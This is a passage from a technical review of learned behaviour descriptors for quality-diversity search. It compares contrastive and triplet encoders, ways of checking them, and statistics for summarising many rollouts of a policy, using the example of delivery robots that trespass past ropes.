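At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities become 9, 6 and −2. The matching view gets a probability of about 0.95, and the loss falls to about 0.05, even though the embeddings have not changed. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* gives a temperature of 0.1 where it defines the loss, but lists 0.15 for the main experiments, chosen from 0.07, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.22. It doesn't report how much the choice affected the results.

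Temperature also determines how much each negative pair matters, because the loss pushes a negative pair apart in proportion to that pair's probability. The push on rollout B is about 200 times as strong as the push on rollout C at a temperature of 0.15, and about 3,000 times as strong at 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the most similar rollouts in the batch. This helps separate the two robots on either side of the ropes, but it also magnifies differences nobody cares about.

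The contrastive loss depends only on the direction of an embedding. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 2 units apart. TeLAPA averages the embeddings of a policy's rollouts, rescales each coordinate, and then uses straight-line distance in its archive. Contrastive training therefore shapes the distances in the archive only indirectly. When TeLAPA retrains the encoder, a second loss, distillation, limits changes in the direction and length of some stored embeddings.

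### A transformer with a summary token

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) uses a larger encoder for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. When the demonstrations come from agents with different aims, the method first embeds the rollouts and groups similar ones, then infers a reward function for each group.

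The encoder receives the complete states and actions instead of a short list of hand-picked features. It first rescales each input dimension so its values follow a normal distribution. States and actions then pass through separate preprocessing networks, which begin with random waves like those in AutoQD and end with a layer that detects short patterns over time. The encoder puts the outputs back in their original order and adds an extra vector, the summary token, at the front.

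This sequence enters a transformer, a network in which every position can draw information directly from every other. The summary token can therefore draw directly on any step, whereas TeLAPA's GRU has to carry an early event forward through each later step. The summary token's final value, a vector of 32 numbers scaled to length 1, is the embedding.

The views come from dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, here 10%. The encoder processes the same rollout twice, with different parts switched off, and the two slightly different embeddings form a positive pair. Both passes use the full rollout, including its final step. Mone and colleagues chose such mild changes because stronger ones could make the behaviour incoherent.

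The full loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

L = 0.5 · L_whole + 1.0 · L_local + 0.5 · L_segment + 1.0 · L_pair

- L_whole applies InfoNCE to the two dropout views of a complete rollout.
- L_local trains a second network to recognise whether a local feature and a summary come from the same rollout, and trains the encoder to make this easy.
- L_segment applies InfoNCE to a complete rollout and shorter segments cut from it.
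- L_pair applies InfoNCE to pairs of segments from the same rollout.

Mone and colleagues tested these terms on simulated robots. Reacher is an arm that reaches for one of six targets, Pusher is an arm that pushes an object to one of six places, and Walker2d is a two-legged robot that runs forward, runs backward or balances. The table gives normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the known behaviours exactly and 0 when they are unrelated:

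| Training | Reacher | Pusher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder, graph clustering of raw rollouts | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Whole-rollout loss only | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Whole-rollout and local losses | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Whole-rollout and segment losses | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| All four losses | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The encoder did worse on Pusher and Walker2d than clustering without an encoder when it was trained with only the whole-rollout loss. Most of the improvement came from the two losses on segments. This result gives some support to TeLAPA's use of crops, because both methods train parts of the same rollout to have similar embeddings. But it is not a direct test of TeLAPA's crops, which are longer and are combined with masks and noise.

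The preprocessing mattered too, at least on Reacher. Without it, the score there fell from 0.84 to 0.36, while Pusher and Walker2d hardly changed.

The full method fell short of a perfect score on Reacher, at 0.84, because the encoder separated 12 groups instead of six. The arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way, a real difference in behaviour that the labels left out. Twelve equal groups that never mix two targets would score 0.84 against six labels.

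These tests mostly involve behaviour that lasts for much of a rollout. An arm with its elbow up, or a robot running backward, is recognisable in almost any segment. The experiments don't show whether the segment losses would preserve a collision that lasts a single step, which most segments would miss.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) later compared this transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent encoder similar to TeLAPA's. The paper examined whether policies that balance several objectives behave similarly when their returns are similar. On two simulated robots, the two encoders identified nearly the same policies as neighbours. But on small grid tasks, the transformer gave more reliable distances, and that reliability matters for an unstructured archive.

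Even the transformer's distances were approximate. In one grid task, consecutive policies were equally far apart under a hand-written descriptor that counted moves, but the learned distances between them ranged from about 0.2 to 0.55.

### Collapse and its remedy

An encoder can satisfy every positive pair by giving all rollouts the same embedding. This failure, called collapse, would make the descriptor useless. InfoNCE discourages it through the negative pairs. If all embeddings are identical, every candidate gets the same probability and the loss is log B, or about 4.16 for a batch of 64. Any encoder that matches views better than chance has a lower loss.

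Partial collapse is harder to notice because the embeddings still vary between rollouts. An embedding of three numbers might vary in only two of them, or two of the numbers might always rise and fall together. When an embedding has only a few dimensions, losing one can merge behaviours that should be separate.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* reduced the embedding from 32 numbers to three, so that distances would be easier to interpret, and added a variance-covariance term "to avoid degenerate embeddings":

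L_VC = λ_var · Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ) + λ_cov · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(z)ᵢⱼ²

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number across the embeddings, and Cov(z)ᵢⱼ is the covariance between the i-th and j-th numbers. The first part penalises a number that hardly varies, so for example a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.9 before weighting, and one of 0.5 contributes 0.5. The second part penalises numbers that carry the same information. The weights were 25 for variance and 1 for covariance, and the whole term was then multiplied by 0.05.

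If the term acts on embeddings of length 1, its variance target can't be met, because the squares of the three numbers add up to 1 and so their standard deviations can't all exceed about 0.58. The penalty then never reaches zero, but it is still smallest when the embeddings spread evenly over all three dimensions. The paper reports no comparison with and without the term, so the size of its benefit is unknown. TeLAPA's loss has no equivalent term for its eight numbers.

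### What the encoder can lose

Some information is lost before training starts. TeLAPA's 11 features include the agent's position, but not the positions of walls, doors or objects, so a detour around an obstacle and a pointless detour can produce the same log. The features also omit the written instruction naming the object to find. No training loss can recover a fact that is absent from the log and can't be inferred from the rest of it. For the delivery robot, a log without the position of the ropes would show different routes but not which one was forbidden.

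For simulated walking robots, *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* replaces the 11 features with 24: summary statistics of the observations and actions, the current reward, the return so far and the time. Summary statistics can hide which joint moved. Including the reward and return also makes the descriptor depend on the score, so two policies with similar movements could end up far apart because one earned more. The paper calls this descriptor a proof of concept and doesn't test the effect of including the reward.

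An encoder can also separate rollouts by where they take place instead of by how the agent responds. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) calls this a shortcut, in which the encoder may identify a policy only from which states or actions are common, not from how its actions depend on the states. The paper's method fits a function from states to actions for each episode. On long rollouts of a one-legged robot, with test data designed to weaken such shortcuts, it identified every policy correctly, while encoders that summarised the history of states and actions became less accurate. It did less well on chess. None of these encoders used contrastive training, so the result shows a general risk rather than a measured fault in TeLAPA.

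The crops may teach TeLAPA's encoder to ignore events near the end of a rollout. This is an inference from the design, since the paper doesn't test it. Suppose the delivery robot hits the dock in the last second of a 20-second rollout. A random crop contains that second about 31% of the time, so both views contain the collision in about 10% of positive pairs, and exactly one view contains it in about 43%. When only one view contains the collision, an encoder that represents it gives the two views different embeddings, which raises the loss. In a rollout of 100 steps, both views contain the final step only about 1% of the time, and exactly one view contains it about 19% of the time.

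Sticky flags protect early events from this effect. If an agent picks up a key a quarter of the way through, the flag is on in every possible crop. But in MiniGrid, completing the task ends the episode, so the decisive event comes at the very end. The encoder may still detect success indirectly, because failed episodes often run until the time limit and the log includes the time. The GRU may also retain the last steps better than earlier ones when it processes a complete rollout. It would take an experiment to tell which of these effects is stronger.

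Masking creates a similar risk for facts that appear in only one feature. TeLAPA masks a feature by setting it to zero, which is also the value of a flag for an event that never happened. A view with the key flag masked therefore looks like a rollout without a key, yet the loss still treats it as a match for the view in which the flag is on. The encoder is more likely to keep information that several features share, such as a route visible in both position and direction. These effects of masking are also inferences.

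Finally, InfoNCE treats every other rollout in the batch as different, even if it shows the same behaviour. If two rollouts in a batch are identical, the correct match can get a probability of at most one half, so the loss for either rollout can't fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69. If they differ only in the starting square, the encoder can reduce the loss by giving that square more weight. TeLAPA lowers this risk by sampling one rollout from each stored set, but different sets can still contain nearly identical behaviour, so the archive could count trivial variations as diversity.

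The results on Reacher suggest that this problem need not be severe. Mone and colleagues used 100 rollouts from each of six policies and batches of 64, so a typical rollout had about ten others from its own policy among its negative pairs. The encoder still formed clear groups. But forming clear groups is easier than what the encoder has to do in TeLAPA, where most policies are slightly altered copies of others in the same archive and it has to measure how much they differ.

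## What makes two rollouts count as alike, and how can that be checked?

In contrastive training, a person or a rule labels which inputs are alike and which are different, and the encoder keeps the differences that help it match those labels. TeLAPA and the encoder of Mone and colleagues take each positive pair (two inputs labelled alike) from a single rollout. Other methods pair two rollouts of the same policy, use human judgements, or pair policies with similar scores.

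The choice matters for the two delivery robots, which both score 0.80 although only one drives through the roped-off area. It also matters for a third robot, which scores 0.80 as well but trespasses in only one episode out of ten. The table shows how each kind of label treats them:

| Source of positive pairs | Careful robot and trespassing robot | Third robot's rare trespass and its usual route |
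|---|---|---|
| Two views of one rollout | Different | Different |
| Two rollouts of one policy | Different | Alike |
| Human judgement | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| Similar scores | Alike | Alike |

Treating two views of one rollout as alike lets the descriptor capture a rare trespass, but also accidents of the episode such as the starting square. TeLAPA's contrastive loss does not pull two rollouts of the same policy together, though its sampling seldom pushes them apart.

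### Two rollouts of the same policy

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, trained encoders to recognise agents by how they play. For each agent, the method draws a reference episode and a positive episode, plus a negative episode from a different agent. If r, p and n are the three embeddings, the loss is

d = (1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))⁻²

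The loss is 0.25 when the positive and the negative are equally far from the reference. It falls to about 0.01 when the negative is 2 units farther away than the positive, and rises to about 0.78 when the negative is 2 units closer.

In a second training task, which needs no negative examples, a policy network receives the embedding of one episode and predicts the same agent's actions in another. The embedding helps only if it contains something about the agent that persists across episodes.

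Grover and colleagues tested the encoders on 25 agents that controlled four-legged robots in simulated wrestling matches. They divided the average distance between embeddings of the same agent by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. A ratio of 1 means that the embeddings don't identify the agent, and lower is better. With both training tasks, the ratio was 0.22 for familiar agents in new pairings and 0.21 for agents absent from training. The prediction task alone gave 0.24 and 0.23. This was slightly better than the triplet loss alone (0.25 and 0.27), even though the triplet loss matches the ratio much more closely.

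The encoders did worse in a cooperative game in which a speaker sends a short binary message to guide a listener. Ratios were 0.50 to 0.58 for familiar listeners but 0.82 to 0.86 for new ones, which is close to no signal. An encoder that separates the policies it was trained on may therefore fail on new policies that a search produces.

Pairs of this kind make the descriptor represent what is constant about a policy. The robot that always trespasses does so in both rollouts of every pair, so the encoder can represent the trespass without increasing the loss. For the robot that trespasses in one episode out of ten, both rollouts contain the trespass in 1% of pairs, and exactly one does in 18%. The loss then mostly favours an encoder that ignores the trespass. This is inferred from the loss rather than measured, but it is a serious drawback for anyone looking for rare failures.

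### Human judgements of similarity

People can say directly which differences matter to them. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, introduced a method, QDHF, that learns from such answers. A judge sees a reference solution x₁ and two others, and picks the one more similar to the reference. If the judge picks x₂, the loss is

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

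Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the embeddings, D is the distance between two of them, and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero when x₃ is at least m farther from the reference than x₂. During the search, QDHF repeatedly draws new triplets from the archive, collects judgements on them and retrains the encoder.

No people judged robots in these experiments. In the two control tasks, a program compared the final positions of a robot arm's tip, or of a robot in a maze, and always picked the closer one. The tasks therefore test whether triplets can recover a known descriptor, not whether people judge behaviour consistently. The table gives normalised QD scores, all measured on the true positions:

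| Method | Arm, all solutions found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AURORA variant | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, encoder trained only before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Search on true positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Over the whole search, QDHF found almost as much as the search that used the true positions. Its archive did not keep everything it found, because solutions with different true positions can share a cell when the learned descriptor distorts distances. In the maze, its final archive had no higher a QD score than those of competing methods, though it covered slightly more positions. This loss matters to a tester who reads the archive to learn how agents behave, whereas someone who only wants good solutions can use everything the search found.

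QDHF used human data only in a third task, where the search varied pictures from a text-to-image model. The judge was a model trained on human similarity judgements. In a blind user study, QDHF's pictures were rated more diverse in 67% of answers, and the best of a random sample in 25%.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) gets more information from each question by asking the judge to name both the most similar pair and the most different pair among three items. This ranks all three distances, so each question has six possible answers instead of two. The paper reports better results than QDHF, but leaves open how to handle judges with different preferences. For example, one judge might group the delivery robots by speed and another by whether they respect the ropes, and an average of the two could blur both distinctions.

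### Similar scores

The score is the cheapest label, because the search has already computed it. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, used it in AURORA-XCon, a version of AURORA that replaces reconstruction with a triplet loss and also deletes most of the archive at regular intervals. Training builds a triplet around each policy in the archive:

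1. Take the policy as the anchor, a.
2. Draw two other policies at random.
3. Use the one whose score is closer to the anchor's as the positive, p, and the other as the negative, n.

The loss adds up over all the triplets:

L = Σ max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. The encoder receives only the recorded states, not the score, so it has to learn features of the movement that predict the score.

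Suppose the anchor is the trespassing delivery robot, which scores 0.80. The two random draws are the careful robot, which also scores 0.80, and a slower trespasser, which scores 0.62. The careful robot becomes the positive, although the slower trespasser behaves more like the anchor. If the careful robot is 0.5 from the anchor, the slower trespasser is 0.3 from it, and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3. Training reduces this loss by moving the careful robot closer to the anchor, the slower trespasser farther away, or both.

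A fixed margin would be hard to choose because, as Grillotti and Cully noted, distances in AURORA's latent space can change greatly between runs and between encoder updates. AURORA-XCon therefore sets the margin m to the archive's current minimum spacing. Once a triplet has zero loss, its negative is at least that far from the anchor, so the two don't compete for the same place in the archive. The loss doesn't guarantee this spacing between policies with similar scores, so they can still compete.

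Coiffard and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks, with 20 seeds and a million evaluations per run. The table gives the median of the best score found. In the two mazes, the score is the negative of the final distance to the goal, so 0 is perfect. On the first three tasks, all three methods also used gradients to improve policies:

| Task | AURORA-XCon | AURORA (reconstruction) | MAP-Elites (hand-written descriptors) |
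|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5,115 | 2,532 | 3,809 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,951 | 6,531 | 6,713 |
| AntMaze | −3.2 | −4.5 | −3.8 |
| Kheperax maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AURORA-XCon was significantly better than both alternatives on the two running tasks, Walker and HalfCheetah. All three methods solved the Kheperax maze, but AURORA needed 1.5 times as many evaluations as the search on final position, and AURORA-XCon needed three times as many. In a separate comparison, the deletions made no significant difference on the running tasks, which suggests that the gains there came from the triplet loss. In the maze, adding only the triplet loss slowed AURORA down.

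These results concern the best single policy, and the loss suits that purpose because it spreads the archive over different levels of performance, which can serve as steps towards a higher one. A tester instead wants to know how many ways agents reach the same score of 0.80, and this loss pulls those policies together. It doesn't have to merge them completely, because it only compares distances, so two policies with equal scores can stay apart as long as lower-scoring ones are farther away. But the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping them apart, and a short embedding has little capacity for differences that don't predict the score.

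Coiffard and colleagues plotted the Walker archives by foot contact, the hand-written descriptor for that task, but did not measure whether policies with equal scores merged. The reconstruction archive covered the space broadly but held many poor policies, while the triplet archive was concentrated in regions with high scores.

### Checking a learned descriptor

A learned descriptor should at least be more useful than an arbitrary one. Coiffard and colleagues ran MAP-Elites with random descriptors, made of two randomly chosen state variables recorded at random moments. AURORA and AURORA-XCon both scored significantly better than this search on every task except AntMaze.

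They also gave MAP-Elites three different hand-written descriptors in the Kheperax maze. With final position, it solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations. With the average readings of the robot's three laser sensors, it took about 900,000. The share of time that each bumper touched a wall was ineffective as a descriptor. The test shows how much an unsuitable descriptor can hinder a search, but it measures only the best score each descriptor leads to, so a descriptor could do well and still fail to distinguish the two delivery robots.

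**Projection onto hand-written descriptors.** Another published check computes a hand-written descriptor for every policy in the archive and compares it with the learned one. Grillotti and Cully coloured each policy by its position in the latent space, then plotted those colours on a map of final positions. If nearby points on the map have similar colours, the two descriptors agree.

Disagreement is harder to interpret. It was a strength in air hockey, where the codes distinguished different routes to the same spot, but a fault in the maze, where the image showed only the final position.

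For the delivery robots, a tester could plot the rollouts in the latent space and colour each one by the share of time spent inside the ropes. If the colours were thoroughly mixed, the descriptor would have failed to capture the trespassing. This check only covers behaviour that somebody has thought to measure, so the descriptor could still miss something else.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis checked whether a policy gets similar descriptors each time it runs. They sampled 100 policies from each of four archives, recorded 32 rollouts per policy, and measured the variance of the descriptors from AutoQD, two versions of AURORA and the hand-written method. Low variance alone is weak evidence that a descriptor is good, because a collapsed encoder gives every rollout the same descriptor. The ratio used by Grover and colleagues avoids this problem by also measuring the distance between policies.

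Retraining the encoder with another random seed tests whether the latent space depends on random variation in training. Coordinates from different training runs are not comparable, since a new encoder may rotate or stretch the space, so *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* combines only summary statistics across seeds, such as the distance between two tasks' archives relative to their spread.

Two encoders can be compared by how much their lists of a policy's nearest neighbours overlap. If each encoder lists ten neighbours and six appear on both lists, the overlap is 6 out of 14 distinct policies, or 0.43. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* mentions this kind of overlap as a way to detect changes in an encoder over time. Using it to compare encoders trained on the same rollouts with different seeds is a proposal.

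In a related check by Mone and colleagues, normalised mutual information scores were stable across five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.00 on Reacher and 0.04 on Walker2d. But agreement between seeds doesn't show that a descriptor captures what matters, because encoders with the same inputs and labels can all miss the same aspects of behaviour.

**Planted differences.** The most direct check is to create rollouts with a known difference in behaviour and see whether the encoder separates them. Mone and colleagues did a version of this in their tests on known behaviours. On two further robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the groups matched the known behaviours perfectly. Hopper was an easy case, since simple clustering of the raw rollouts also succeeded.

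The split by elbow direction on Reacher is closer to what a tester needs, although nobody deliberately introduced that difference. The reward depended only on the fingertip's distance from the target, yet for one target the two groups had average elbow angles of −0.92 and +1.96 radians. So a contrastive encoder can find a lasting difference that does not affect the reward.

A stricter test would hold the score constant and vary the size of the difference. For the delivery robots, it could work like this:

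1. Copy the careful robot and change its route so that it spends eight seconds inside the ropes, adjusting its speed to keep the score at 0.80.
2. Record 50 rollouts of each robot from the same starting points.
3. Embed all 100 rollouts with the finished encoder, without retraining it.
4. Count how often a rollout's nearest neighbour comes from the same robot. About 50% would mean that the encoder can't tell them apart.
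5. Repeat with trespasses of four, two and one seconds to find the shortest one that the encoder separates.

The test also needs a harmless difference for comparison, such as a slightly wider turn at the start. If the encoder separates the turns more clearly than the trespass, an archive built on it will tend to fill with different turns. This protocol is a proposal. The published tests with planted behaviours did not control the score in this way.

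**Prediction of human judgements.** Ding and colleagues set aside some judgements and measured how often the encoder predicted them correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. On the robot arm, higher accuracy went with a higher QD score. A program made those judgements, but the same check would work with people, and with encoders trained without human labels. A tester could ask people to compare a few hundred triplets of rollouts and count how often the encoder agrees with them.

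### Policies that only look novel to the encoder

Even an encoder that passes these checks may fail once a search runs on it. The search favours policies whose embeddings are far from those already stored, whether the distance comes from new behaviour or from an encoder error.

Suppose the encoder badly misplaces one policy in a thousand. This would hardly matter in a random sample. But a search with a million evaluations would produce about 1,000 misplaced policies, and their errors would make them more likely to enter the archive, while most accurately placed policies would be rejected for being too close to one already there. In an archive of 5,000 policies, the misplaced ones could take up to a fifth of the places.

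Hand-written descriptors can have a similar problem, and *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests learned or preference-based descriptors as a remedy. Learned descriptors may be worse in one respect, because their errors are harder to foresee than the gaps in a hand-written one.

In the closest published case, Grillotti and Cully tested a version of AURORA that preferentially copied the policies with the largest autoencoder reconstruction errors. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) calls this error "surprise" and selects for it to push the search into new parts of the state space. After 1,000 iterations, the surprise-based version covered more final positions than random selection did, both in the maze and with the six-legged robot. But with the robot, coverage dropped significantly after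 5,000 iterations. Grillotti and Cully suspect, but did not test, that the archive filled with outliers, which then spoiled the autoencoder's training. Their search also selected for encoder error deliberately, whereas an ordinary search would do so only as a side effect.

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* reports an experiment in which TeLAPA sometimes took a parent from another task's archive, chosen partly for its distance from the current archive in latent space. When it did this at 30% of steps, the average success rate fell from 0.71 to 0.60, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The paper concludes that the imported behaviours were different but not useful for the task. Encoder error could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

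One reply to the objection is that retraining can correct the encoder's errors. AURORA and QDHF both retrain the encoder on policies from the archive, including any admitted by mistake. On the robot arm, QDHF's final archive scored 56.4 with retraining and 31.8 without it. However, retraining did not improve the final archive in the maze. The gain on the arm may also simply reflect better training data, since the encoder without retraining had learned only from random solutions.

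Whether retraining corrects false novelty also depends on the labels. If two rollouts have distant embeddings but a human judge labels them as alike, the triplet loss will move the embeddings closer together. InfoNCE has no such correction, so retraining on a falsely novel rollout can reinforce the error.

TeLAPA adds another safeguard by storing only policies that still succeed at their task. This excludes useless behaviour that looks new, but it can let in trivial variations among successful policies.

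A measurement that played no part in the search gives stronger protection. For example, AutoQD's lead on the hand-written grid for Ant can't be just an artefact of its own features. Where no hand-written measurement exists, a tester could train a second encoder on different positive pairs and use it only on the final archive. If two policies are far apart under the first encoder but close together under the second, the tester should watch their rollouts before counting them as different behaviours. This would catch false novelty, but not different behaviours that the first encoder merged, because the archive may already have discarded one of them during the search.

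## How are many rollouts of one policy summarised?

An encoder gives one embedding per rollout, but an archive needs one descriptor per policy. TeLAPA runs every candidate policy for 50 episodes before deciding whether to store it, which yields 50 embeddings of eight numbers each. A policy summary reduces these to a few statistics that can be compared across policies. The usual statistic is the average. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of 50 rollouts per policy, though their workflow allows other functions.

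### TeLAPA's three statistics

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* defines three statistics. Let z⁽ᵐ⁾ be the embedding of rollout m, and let M be the number of rollouts. The first two are the mean embedding and the standard deviation across rollouts:

z_mean = (1/M) · Σₘ z⁽ᵐ⁾

z_std = √[ (1/M) · Σₘ (z⁽ᵐ⁾ − z_mean)² ]

For the third, TeLAPA also computes a vector zₜ⁽ᵐ⁾ for each step t of a rollout. It takes the standard deviation of these vectors over the rollout's Tₘ steps, then averages the result over all rollouts:

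z_time = (1/M) · Σₘ √[ (1/Tₘ) · Σₜ (zₜ⁽ᵐ⁾ − z̄⁽ᵐ⁾)² ]

Here z̄⁽ᵐ⁾ is the average of the step vectors in rollout m. The squares and roots apply to each of the eight numbers separately, so each statistic is a vector of eight numbers.

The mean gives the policy's average behaviour. If the encoder represents trespassing, a delivery robot that always drives through the ropes has a different mean from one that never does. The standard deviation across rollouts measures how much behaviour varies between runs, as with a robot that trespasses in one episode out of ten. The deviation within a rollout measures change during an episode. A robot that waits at the ropes for ten seconds and then races to the dock should have a higher value than one that drives steadily. This statistic ignores order, so racing first and waiting afterwards could give the same value.

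### Normalisation by median and interquartile range

The eight numbers of a raw embedding can have very different scales, and the number with the widest range would dominate any distance. TeLAPA therefore rescales each one with statistics from a bank of stored rollout sets. It computes the mean embedding of every set in the bank, then finds the median of these means and their interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the values. The normalised mean is

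ẑ = (z_mean − median) / max(IQR / 1.349, 0.001)

The middle half of a normal distribution is 1.349 standard deviations wide, so one normalised unit corresponds to about one standard deviation of the bank. Suppose the middle half of the bank runs from 0.20 to 0.60 on some coordinate, with a median of 0.35. The scale is 0.40 / 1.349 ≈ 0.30, so a policy with a raw mean of 0.65 gets a normalised value of (0.65 − 0.35) / 0.30 ≈ 1.

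A few extreme policies barely affect the median and IQR, but they could inflate a standard deviation and so leave all the other policies close together after scaling. But if most policies hardly differ on a coordinate, its scale becomes very small, and the few that do differ end up far from the rest. This separation is useful if the coordinate captures an unusual behaviour, but harmful if it contains mostly noise. The lower limit of 0.001 on the scale reduces the effect only in extreme cases.

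By default, TeLAPA uses only the normalised mean to place a policy in the archive. It also stores the two standard deviations, but they don't affect whether two policies count as different.

### What the mean hides

Suppose the first number of an embedding records whether an agent goes left (−1), straight (0) or right (1), and the second is always 0. One policy goes left in half its rollouts and right in the other half. Another always goes straight. Both policies have a mean embedding of (0, 0), although the first never goes straight. The standard deviation across rollouts is (1, 0) for the first policy and (0, 0) for the second, so it distinguishes them.

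The standard deviation measures how much behaviour varies, but not in what way. A policy that ends half its rollouts on the left at −1 and half on the right at 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but so does a policy whose rollouts are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. Summarising each coordinate separately also loses information about how the coordinates vary together. If one policy's rollouts are split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both policies have the same mean and standard deviation in each coordinate.

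Averaging scores also hides how much they vary between rollouts. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that infinitely many distributions of returns have the same expected return. For example, a policy that always earns 0.80 has the same mean score as one that earns 0.88 nine times out of ten and 0.08 the tenth time.

A reliable policy can have a high standard deviation. If the goal is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, an agent that always heads for it goes left in some rollouts and right in others. An agent that always walks away from the goal could produce the same set of directions, and therefore the same mean and standard deviation. A tester could tell the two apart by running both policies from the same starting conditions and comparing their rollouts pair by pair. They would be 2 units apart on the left–right axis in every pair.

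### Rare failures and sampling error

Suppose that 49 of a policy's 50 rollouts have the same embedding and the other, a failure, lies at a distance D from them. The failure moves the mean by D/50 = 0.02D. The standard deviation along that direction is √(0.02 × 0.98) · D = 0.14D, seven times as large. The table compares five statistics on this policy and on the one that goes left or right. A policy whose rollouts are all identical would have a value of 0 in every row:

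| Statistic | 25 rollouts at −1, 25 at 1 | 1 rollout in 50 at distance D |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 0 | 0.02D |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.14D |
| Interquartile range | 2 | 0 |
| Average distance between two rollouts | 1.02 | 0.04D |
| Largest distance between two rollouts | 2 | D |

TeLAPA's archive starts with a minimum spacing of 0.10 between policies. At that spacing, D would have to exceed 5 normalised units for the policy's mean to distinguish it from an otherwise identical policy that never fails. Adding the standard deviation to the descriptor, scaled in the same way, would lower that threshold to 0.71.

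Real rollouts also vary for harmless reasons, and this variation can hide failures. Suppose the ordinary rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.5 on some coordinate and the failures lie 2 units away. A failure rate of 1 in 50 raises the standard deviation from 0.50 to only 0.57. A standard deviation estimated from 50 rollouts typically varies by about 0.05 by chance, so the increase would be hard to notice.

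No statistic can detect a failure that never occurs in the sample. A failure that occurs in 1% of rollouts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of appearing at least once in 50 rollouts, and it takes about 300 rollouts to raise that chance to 95%. If 50 rollouts contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 5.8%.

The mean also has a sampling error, equal to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rollouts. For the policy that goes left or right, 50 rollouts give an error of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 on the first axis, which is larger than TeLAPA's initial spacing of 0.10. An exact copy of this policy could therefore enter the archive as a new behaviour. This follows from the formulas, and *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* doesn't report how often it happens.

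Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, describe a related bias in MAP-Elites. When the search runs each policy only once, a policy with a highly variable descriptor can fill several cells, so its descendants are more likely to survive. Flageat and Cully also tested how many runs a reliable measurement needs, by comparing estimates from various sample sizes with a reference based on 16,384 runs per policy. The error levelled off at about 512 runs, whereas earlier studies had used 50. The paper uses 512 runs only to check finished archives, because running every candidate that often during a search would take a lot of computation.

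### Why averaging works better for kernel features

AutoQD also describes a policy by an average, yet its average can distinguish policies that a plain mean would confuse. The difference lies in what it averages. Take a single number x for each rollout and the wave cos(πx), which is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = ±1:

| Policy | Mean of x | Standard deviation of x | Mean of cos(πx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
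| Half at −1, half at 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Evenly spread from −1.73 to 1.73 | 0 | 1 | −0.14 |

The mean of one wave separates all three policies here. Other distributions could have the same mean for that wave but would have different means for waves of other frequencies, so AutoQD computes means for many waves.

Averaging a contrastive embedding does not generally separate distributions, because very different sets of rollouts can have the same average for each of its eight numbers. InfoNCE compares individual rollouts, so it does not discourage an encoder from placing "straight" exactly halfway between "left" and "right". A policy that always goes straight would then have the same average as one that goes left half the time and right half the time.

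A simple proposed remedy is to pass each rollout's embedding through, say, 100 random waves and average the results across rollouts. The averages would approximately preserve the distribution of embeddings, though they couldn't restore anything the encoder had left out. AutoQD instead averages over individual steps, so it loses track of which steps belong to the same rollout.

Even then, a rare failure would be hard to detect. With the Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of two rollouts are at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so one failure in 50 rollouts moves the average by at most 0.028. The average contains information about the failure, but the sampling error for a policy with varied rollouts can be as large as 0.14, so 50 rollouts may not be enough to recover it.

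### Keeping more than an average

The most direct alternative is to keep all the embeddings. Fifty embeddings of eight numbers each come to 400 numbers per policy, or about 100,000 for TeLAPA's target archive of 256 policies, which is trivial to store. TeLAPA already stores rollout data so that it can recompute descriptors later.

Comparing two sets of embeddings is harder. One option is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the embeddings in one set have to move to match the other. It is 1 between the policy that goes left or right and the one that goes straight, so it detects a difference that the mean misses. But for the failure in one rollout out of 50, it is only 0.02D, the same as the shift of the mean. Most distances between distributions weight a behaviour by how often it occurs, but a tester may want to weight it by how bad it is.

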